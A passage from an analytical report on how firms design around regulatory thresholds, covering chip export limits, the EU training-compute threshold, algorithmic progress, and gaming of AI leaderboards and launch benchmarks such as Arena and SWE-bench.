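| Chip | Quantity that kept it outside the rule | Limit | Chip's value | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Connection speed, GB/s | 600 | 400 | 33% |
| RTX 4090D, for gaming | Total processing performance | 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |
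| H20 | Total processing performance | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | Total processing performance | 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |

Five chips are too few for the statistical method used in the Pakistani case, but their history makes it unnecessary. Nvidia introduced each chip for the Chinese market after the limit appeared, and each was below the limit on a quantity named in the rule.

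The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, so the H20 could keep fast memory while staying under the threshold. Its processing score is about 15% of the H100's, which makes it much worse for training, but its memory delivers about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the most common version of the H100. Memory speed matters when a language model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would run language models more than 20% faster than the H100. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it then does more calculation each time it reads the parameters.

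Designing to a published limit is lawful. A limit defines which products exporters may sell, and these chips did have the lower specifications. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to let China do AI, she would restrict exports of the new chip the next day. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, under criteria that now covered memory speed as well as connection speed. The government agreed to grant licences that summer.

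Under a rule that took effect in January 2026, the Commerce Department reviews licence applications for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 GB/s. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, but AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before the rule, so its score isn't evidence that AMD designed the chip to stay under the limit. If the closeness is no accident, officials chose the limit to fit the chip.

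### Do models cluster below 10^25 FLOP?

There appears to be no published bunching study of AI training compute. The most useful public data come from Epoch AI, which had identified more than 30 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold by June 2025. The threshold has not stopped leading developers from training larger models, which is consistent with the economics of notches, where people move to a notch from just above it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about four times the threshold, so Meta would have had to give up roughly three-quarters of the compute to stay below it. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up only 17%. Any bunching should therefore come from models somewhat behind the frontier.

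Some well-known models fall just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The usual formula, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, it gives 7.8 × 10^24. Neither total is evidence that the developer aimed to stay under the threshold. Meta had already released a 70-billion-parameter model in July 2023, before European legislators agreed on the threshold, and other developers adopted similar sizes. Training a model of that size on a typical amount of data for the time takes slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. A study of bunching below the threshold would have to correct for such models, just as a tax study would for taxpayers who declare round numbers.

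Too few models have been trained with around 10^26 FLOP for a count to be informative, but the threshold that President Biden's executive order set there did not keep xAI below it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with more than four times that amount. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced in early January 2025 that pre-training was complete, while the order was still in force. The order mainly required companies to report to the government, so staying under the threshold had little benefit.

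### Why a cluster would be hard to detect

Suppose a smooth curve predicts six models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and nine appear. If models arrive independently, the count has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4, so the excess of three is about 1.2 standard deviations. A count of nine or more would occur about 15% of the time without any bunching. The same 50% excess would be unmistakable among taxpayers if 600 were expected and 900 observed, because it would be more than 12 standard deviations.

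Counting the models just above the threshold as well gives slightly stronger evidence. If the three extra models came from an equally wide range there, where six were also expected, that range would now contain three. A split with at least nine of the twelve models below the threshold would occur by chance about 7% of the time. This is still weak evidence, and it assumes that the prediction of six on each side is correct. With so few models, that prediction would itself be uncertain.

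Errors in the compute figures would make the cluster even harder to see. The range from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 is narrower than the 30% error that the Commission permits. Most figures available to researchers are outside estimates, which are less precise. Epoch AI intends even its "confident" estimates to be correct only to within about a factor of three. If that means 90% of them fall within that factor of the true value, a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP has about a 13% chance of appearing in the right range and a 44% chance of appearing above the threshold.

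Garicano and colleagues used French firms to illustrate how measurement error can hide a break at a threshold. They estimated that the error in declared headcounts had a standard deviation of 0.12 on a logarithmic scale, and the break at 50 employees was easy to see. When they simulated an error of 0.5, the break became almost impossible to see. A factor-of-three error in compute is larger still, at about 0.67 on the same scale.

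Training compute also changes much faster than incomes or firm sizes. A developer whose model falls just short of the threshold one year may be far above it the next, so pooling several years to get more models mixes very different distributions. Rising computing costs, a chip shortage or a new training method could also create a temporary cluster of models unrelated to the law.

The French payroll study suggests a better test. The Commission's AI Office could request the technical documentation for models on both sides of the line, recalculate each model's compute by one fixed method, and compare the result with the developer's figure. Honest differences in method should produce similar gaps at 7 × 10^24 and at 1.1 × 10^25. If developers' figures were too low mainly for models whose recalculated total was just above 10^25, and by just enough to bring them below it, even a handful of models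 could show underreporting to avoid the threshold, which cannot be seen from the count of nine against six.

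## Why regulated inputs lose their link to capability

A developer that keeps its training compute below 10^25 FLOP does not necessarily end up with a weaker model, because it can spend the savings on other improvements. The compute figure would be correct, but it would be a less reliable indicator of capability than it was when legislators chose the threshold.

The economist Robert Lucas set out the general argument behind this worry in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time predicted a policy's effects by fitting large statistical models to past data and then changing the policy variables. Lucas objected that the fitted numbers reflect decisions people made under the old policy. People decide differently under a new policy, so the numbers change too.

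One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their own price rises, they partly mistake general inflation for extra demand and produce more. As long as average inflation is steady, higher inflation consistently goes with higher output in the data. If a government permanently raises inflation to exploit this, sellers come to expect the higher rate, and output returns to where it was.

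Lucas accepted that the econometric models he criticized forecast well over short periods. A formula that links compute to capability could likewise be accurate until a law relies on it. Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the economic trouble of the 1970s his critique explained, so the size of any such effect has to be measured case by case.

### Capability has several inputs

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65. They related the score to training compute, F:

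capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the effect of more compute, and b covers everything else. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39. Meta released these models before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so the estimate describes a developer that was free to choose its compute.

A fuller version would list the inputs that b leaves out:

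capability = f(F, A, D, R, I)

A is algorithmic efficiency, D is data quality, R is reinforcement learning, and I is inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers. The European total includes compute for reinforcement learning, but R is separate here because it can improve a model much more per operation than pre-training does. A developer chooses all five inputs together, so a law that makes F more expensive gives the developer a reason to invest more in the others, and b rises as a result.

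### A small example

Suppose capability depends on training compute, F, and on everything else, S, and that doubling either one adds 10 points:

capability = 10 × log2(F) + 10 × log2(S)

Four developers have budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a unit of either input costs 1. Without a rule, each developer does best by splitting its budget equally between the two inputs. A new rule then imposes a fixed cost of 6 on any developer whose F is above 2.

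| Budget | F, no rule | S, no rule | Capability, no rule | F, with rule | S, with rule | Capability, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 60 | 2 | 14 | 48 |

The two larger developers cut their compute to 2 and spend the rest on other inputs. The largest could pay the cost and split its remaining 10 equally, but it would then reach only 46 points.

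Before the rule, scores rise by 20 points with each doubling of compute. Compute itself accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 10 appear because developers that buy more compute also buy more of everything else. A regulator relying on this relationship would expect any model with F = 2 to score 20. Under the rule, three models use exactly that much compute but score 20, 36 and 48, so compute no longer distinguishes between them. The fitted slope rises from 20 points per doubling to about 35.

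If the rule cost 2 instead of 6, the largest developer would pay it and train with F = 7, and only the developer with a budget of 8 would cut back to the threshold. This is closer to what has happened in Europe, where leading developers have trained well above 10^25 FLOP.

The example also assumes that other inputs easily replace compute. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to circumvent because using less of it generally produces a weaker model. Even in this example, the largest developer loses 12 of its 60 points by staying at the threshold.

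### Progress that would happen anyway

The term b also rises for reasons unrelated to any law. Lucas wrote in a footnote that some of the drift in fitted relationships comes from technological change rather than from people adapting to policy.

AI researchers call this drift algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates it at about 3× a year, using pre-training data from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. With k at 0.168, that is about 6× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16× or 60×, depending on how the data are averaged. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes training done after pre-training.

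The table applies each rate to the European threshold for two years. The capability gains use Ho and colleagues' value of k. On their scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Compute that 10^25 FLOP would then be equivalent to | Capability gain at 10^25 FLOP | Gain as a share of the GPT-4 to GPT-5 gap | Compute needed to match the original 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
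| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 9.0 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 35% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 3.6 × 10^26 | 0.60 | 57% | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2.6 × 10^27 | 0.93 | 89% | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 3.6 × 10^28 | 1.38 | 131% | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold corresponds to a quite different level of capability within two years. At MIRI's rates, a developer could match the original model using less than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission usually starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

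These rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' result depends heavily on k, and using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. MIRI's 60× averages nine levels of benchmark performance. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that one of those levels implies about 30,000× a year, based on less than seven months of releases. Without it, the weighted average falls to about 25×. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two inefficient models that a critic suspected were behind the high figures, still gave 16× and 44×.

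MIRI's rates also measure how quickly developers match a capability that another developer has already reached, often by learning from the leader's model. They do not measure how far a developer could exceed the frontier with 10^25 FLOP, so the capability gains in the last two rows are probably too high.

The source of the progress is also unclear. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it may come from better training data, some of which larger models generated. Researchers usually leave the compute used to train the larger model out of the smaller model's total, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from uncounted compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains also depend on scale. In its experiments, a modern architecture was about 6 times more efficient than an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more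 efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the rate at 10^25 FLOP is an extrapolation.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on later stages. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made the later stages much more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model built with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new training performs as well as one built with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of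 the older later-stage training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but doing so would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time. It was under time pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weaker coding as "a big disaster".

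In this case, the link between compute and capability weakened without anyone gaming the measure. Epoch gives only commercial and technical reasons for the change, and the rules in force gave OpenAI little reason to want a lower compute figure. President Trump had revoked the American threshold of 10^26 operations, California had not yet enacted SB 53, and both models are very likely above 10^25 FLOP.

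Epoch AI's comparison relies on outside estimates. For GPT-4.5, Epoch had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP total. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilisation gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The Commission exempts exploratory research, so a developer can use more compute overall while its regulated total falls.

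### Adding different kinds of compute

The European total counts an operation of reasoning training the same as an operation of pre-training. Epoch AI argues that this can badly understate a model's capability, and compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

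Ho and colleagues score GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, at 2.28, a gain of 0.51. Their formula predicts that 10% more ordinary training compute would add only 0.016, and that a gain of 0.51 would take about 21 times more compute. Part of o1's gain comes from the extra compute it uses when it answers, rather than from training.

A regulator could give reasoning training a heavier weight, but the right weight would keep changing. Epoch notes that the benefit may depend on the quality of the pre-trained model and the reward model. The problem may shrink, however. Epoch reports that compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, and if that continues, it will soon be a large part of the total. Further gains would then require a noticeable increase in total compute. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 partly for this reason.

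### Distillation and inference as substitutes

A small model distilled from a large one can need far less training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. Distillation is now common among leading developers. Meta, for instance, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one, Behemoth. Because the Commission exempts the larger model's training compute, a distilled model can be much more capable than one would expect from the compute that counts under the regulation.

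But distillation requires a teacher model that someone has already trained. Epoch notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not give access to higher ones. Distillation can therefore substitute for training compute for developers that are catching up, but somebody still has to pay for the large model.

Inference compute works differently because someone has to pay for it with every answer. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per answer, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari adds that the American and European thresholds attach no duties to inference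 compute.

Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and needs 10,000 extra tokens for each answer. At two operations per parameter per token, each answer takes an extra 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so the compute saved in training would cover about 50 billion answers. A popular chatbot could eventually give that many, so its developer has a reason to train the larger model instead. Someone who wanted a few dangerous answers would need almost no extra compute. Inference is therefore a better substitute for training in the rare, high-risk uses that regulators worry about than in ordinary commercial use.

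### Is compute still a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler propose training compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination. Evaluations can then determine which safeguards those models need. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while capability evaluations cost more and come later. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until its release.

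*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of hard-coded thresholds, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler responded that she had paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for.

Some of their 2024 advice is now outdated. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much. Under that rule, the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would not count. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, later proposed reviewing the threshold regularly.

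The filter still seems to catch the leading developers. Epoch expects the most capable models to remain among those with the most compute, and even GPT-5, with its smaller training run, is probably above the European threshold.

Training compute is a much less reliable guide to capability for models behind the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, scored between 25 and 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the average of ten benchmarks that MIRI used. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored 65.9. Epoch estimates that it was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover Llama but not the more capable DeepSeek model.

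DeepSeek's compute total could be higher under the Commission's rules, because Epoch's estimates leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. But it would have to be 2.6 times higher to reach the threshold. V3.2-Exp can also reason at length before it answers, which Llama 3.1 was not trained to do, and later models may have had more preparation for the benchmarks. These differences probably explain some of the gap in scores, and they can also make a model more useful without adding much to its regulated total.

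Much smaller models are improving too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities are likely to take less than a year to reach open models that run on a personal computer.

The threshold may also catch too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. Some may be well behind the frontier, as Llama 3.1 405B now is.

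Whether regulators should respond by raising or lowering the threshold depends on their aim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. In Ho and colleagues' formula, that adds about 0.27 to capability each year, and better methods add another 0.30. New models trained with 10^25 FLOP therefore become more capable each year but fall further behind the frontier. A regulator concerned about a fixed level of danger would want to lower the threshold, while one concerned only with the most advanced models would want to raise it.

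### How to detect substitution caused by a rule

Technical progress and competition could explain most of the cases above. To show that a rule caused developers to replace training compute with other inputs, researchers would need to find a change when or where the rule began to bind.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, at about the same time as the new reasoning methods appeared, so anyone who simply compared the periods before and after would attribute the effects of a technical advance to the law. Developers may also have started to adapt as soon as legislators agreed on the threshold, well before any duties applied.

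A better test would compare models at different distances from the threshold. General progress raises capability at every level of compute, though not necessarily by the same amount. If developers are responding to the law, models just below 10^25 FLOP should be unusually capable for their compute, compared with models at 3 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25, and this difference should appear only after developers knew about the threshold. Researchers could also compare developers that sell in the European Union with those that don't, although many large developers offer the same models worldwide.

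The most convincing evidence would be a change that makes sense only because of how the law counts compute. For example, the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible. Publishing a dataset helps competitors and does not improve the developer's own model. If developers near 10^25 FLOP began to publish their synthetic data while those further from the threshold kept theirs private, technical progress would not explain the difference well.

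## Leaderboard rankings and launch benchmarks

People who find training compute a poor guide to capability can look at test results instead. The website Arena publishes the best-known public ranking of chatbots. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a company, which was called LMArena until January 2026.

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Arena (2026) counts more than 82 million votes.

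### How votes become a ranking

A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength and predicts each contest from the difference between two strengths. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the probability that model m beats model n as

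P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_n − ξ_m))

where ξ is a model's strength. The software looks for the set of strengths that best fits the recorded votes. It gives less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so frequent pairings do not dominate the result.

Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. A 20-point lead gives an expected win rate of 53%, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 50 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged.

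The scores are also uncertain. If a model meets equally strong opponents and there are no ties, its score has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given every model's margin of error.

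A top place on a leaderboard has commercial value because customers, journalists and investors treat it as a summary of quality. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. A developer can announce that its model is first with a lead of only three points, although a lead that small is little help to a customer deciding which model to buy.

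### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. They combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began after the team noticed that Arena showed a Cohere model less often than proprietary rivals.

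The most serious finding by Singh and colleagues concerns private testing on Arena, which lets developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and see their scores privately. In contests collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. No academic lab had any private variants. A developer could test many variants, release the one that scored best and never reveal how the others did.

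The second finding is that developers receive unequal shares of Arena's data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt the site sends to it, so it can see what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%.

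To test how much such data help, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in how much of their fine-tuning data came from Arena. An AI judge then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of fine-tuning data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
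|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Prompts also recur on Arena, so old ones are useful for preparing a model. About 7% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It correctly objects that the experiment did not show that Arena data would raise a score from human voters, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, and nobody has shown a gain of that size on the live site.

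LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Its estimate rises to 38.6% when open-weight models are included, which is close to LMArena's figure, so most of the gap comes from which models are counted as open.

LMArena also denied having an unstated policy that favoured large developers. It said that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that developers may test several variants. A small lab reading the earlier rules could easily have missed that option.

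Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its more recent policy, adopts some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow no withdrawals | Not adopted. Developers see private results first and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No published number, only "subject to our system's constraints" |
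| Remove old models at equal rates across proprietary, open-weight and open-source groups | No such rule |
| Choose the pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty most | Not adopted, but public models now usually have an equal chance of appearing |
| List every model removed | Adopted: a public list of retired models |

Models did not always have an equal chance of appearing. In its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) said that it showed higher-scoring models more often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists other fixes, including a filter for users with abnormal voting patterns and a correction for voters who favour whichever answer is on the left. Not every change has increased transparency. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but under the current policy it promises only a fraction of the data.

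### What testing many variants is worth

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will by chance be about 20 points (2.0 standard errors) above the variants' true level.

Votes cast after release don't have this bias. If Arena pools them with the earlier votes, the remaining bias is proportional to the earlier votes' share of the total. The table assumes 1,200 votes for each variant before release.

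| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess at release | After 2,000 new votes | After 10,000 new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14, and ties would lower that figure, so the two calculations roughly agree. The excess is therefore temporary and modest, though the ranking gets the most attention in launch week. Since September 2025, LMArena has marked the scores of models it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

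Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures came from a simulation, and LMArena objected that its variance was arbitrary. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the size of the effect depends almost entirely on the variance chosen.

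The team also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. Both sides are right, because a developer can exploit noise by testing many copies and keeping the best.

Variants usually do differ, though. If the true levels of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best scorer is expected to be about 45 points above the average. About 9 of those points are luck and will fade, and about 36 are a real advantage with Arena's voters. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But voters may reward a quality that customers do not need, such as length or a cheerful tone, and more votes from the same public will not remove that advantage.

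Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other developers' private variants, so they do not know how much Meta or Google gained. They did compare two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1417, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena differed from the one people could download. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version".

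The Decoder (2025) reported that Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Adjusting for length and formatting moved the model from second place to fifth. The standard version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

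That fall is probably too large for luck alone. Customisation explains most of it, and Arena confirmed in a statement that Meta had customised the model, so this is a documented case of gaming. The separate accusation that Meta trained its models on test questions remains unproven, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, flatly denied it.

Maverick had already done worse on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. On a reading test with stories of 120,000 tokens, Maverick scored 28.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Arena could not have detected this weakness because it limited prompts to 12,000 characters.

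Arena now requires developers seeking an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule bars developers from listing one model and releasing another, as Meta did, but they can still tune the released model to voters' taste.

### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Benchmarks with fixed questions and automatic marking do not depend on voters' taste, but the marking may be wrong, and test questions or answers may be in a model's training data, which is known as contamination.

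SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects and tests their fixes automatically. For a long time, developers competed on it at almost every launch. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

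The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. That rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI picked the 138 most likely to be faulty. Even so, 16% is far larger than the gap between leading models' scores at a typical launch.

The two faults also reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the original programmers' fix for a bug, a model that has memorized that fix will pass, while one that works out a different correct fix will fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model has memorized more of the original fixes. This could happen without developers intending it, because the bugs and their fixes were on the public internet, where companies collect training data. Such contamination is drift unless someone can show that a developer sought out the answers or knowingly kept them in the training data.

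In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has rated the older test "Flawed" since September.

Marking rules can change a score even when the questions are sound. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, from 36 to 43 on its index after the firm began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The larger model, Maverick, rose by only one point. The models had not changed, so the old scores partly reflected how closely they followed a format.

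### The choice of harness

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. In September 2026, the choice of harness changed one of the year's most widely discussed results by 37 percentage points.

ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

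OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This is true only of the score the model achieved with features of OpenAI's own tools. Customers who use those tools get the same features, so this score may be the better guide to what the whole product can do. However, it is not comparable with a competitor's result from the standard harness. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

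ARC Prize published both numbers, so anyone could see how much the harness contributed. Arena does something similar for coding by listing models that run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding software, as separate entries.

### What a launch table leaves out

Developers usually announce a model with a table of benchmark scores, and they choose which benchmarks to include. Suppose two models are equally capable, and the gap between their scores varies by chance from one benchmark to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the 8 most favourable to its own model, the table can be expected to show an average lead of about 2.8 points, probably with a win in every row, even though every score is correct.

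Choosing a different variant for each row makes this worse, because no single model then earned all the scores in the column. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was senior enough to hear about it, but he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His account is strong evidence, but a record of which variant produced which score would be stronger.

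Selective reporting is usually hard to document because readers can't see the results a developer leaves out. A benchmark may drop out of a table because the model did badly on it, because every model now gets nearly full marks, or because an audit found it faulty. OpenAI, for example, had a good public reason to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified. Willison proposed that each top score on Arena come with the number of variants the developer had tried and the scores of those it did not release. This kind of disclosure would also help with launch benchmarks.

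### How much of the growth is real

Arena scores are a weak guide to progress over several years. They measure only differences between models, so a rising top score means that new models beat older ones, and that comparison depends on the older models continuing to compete. But Singh and colleagues found that Arena had reduced 205 of the 243 public models to almost no contests, while officially listing only 47 as retired.

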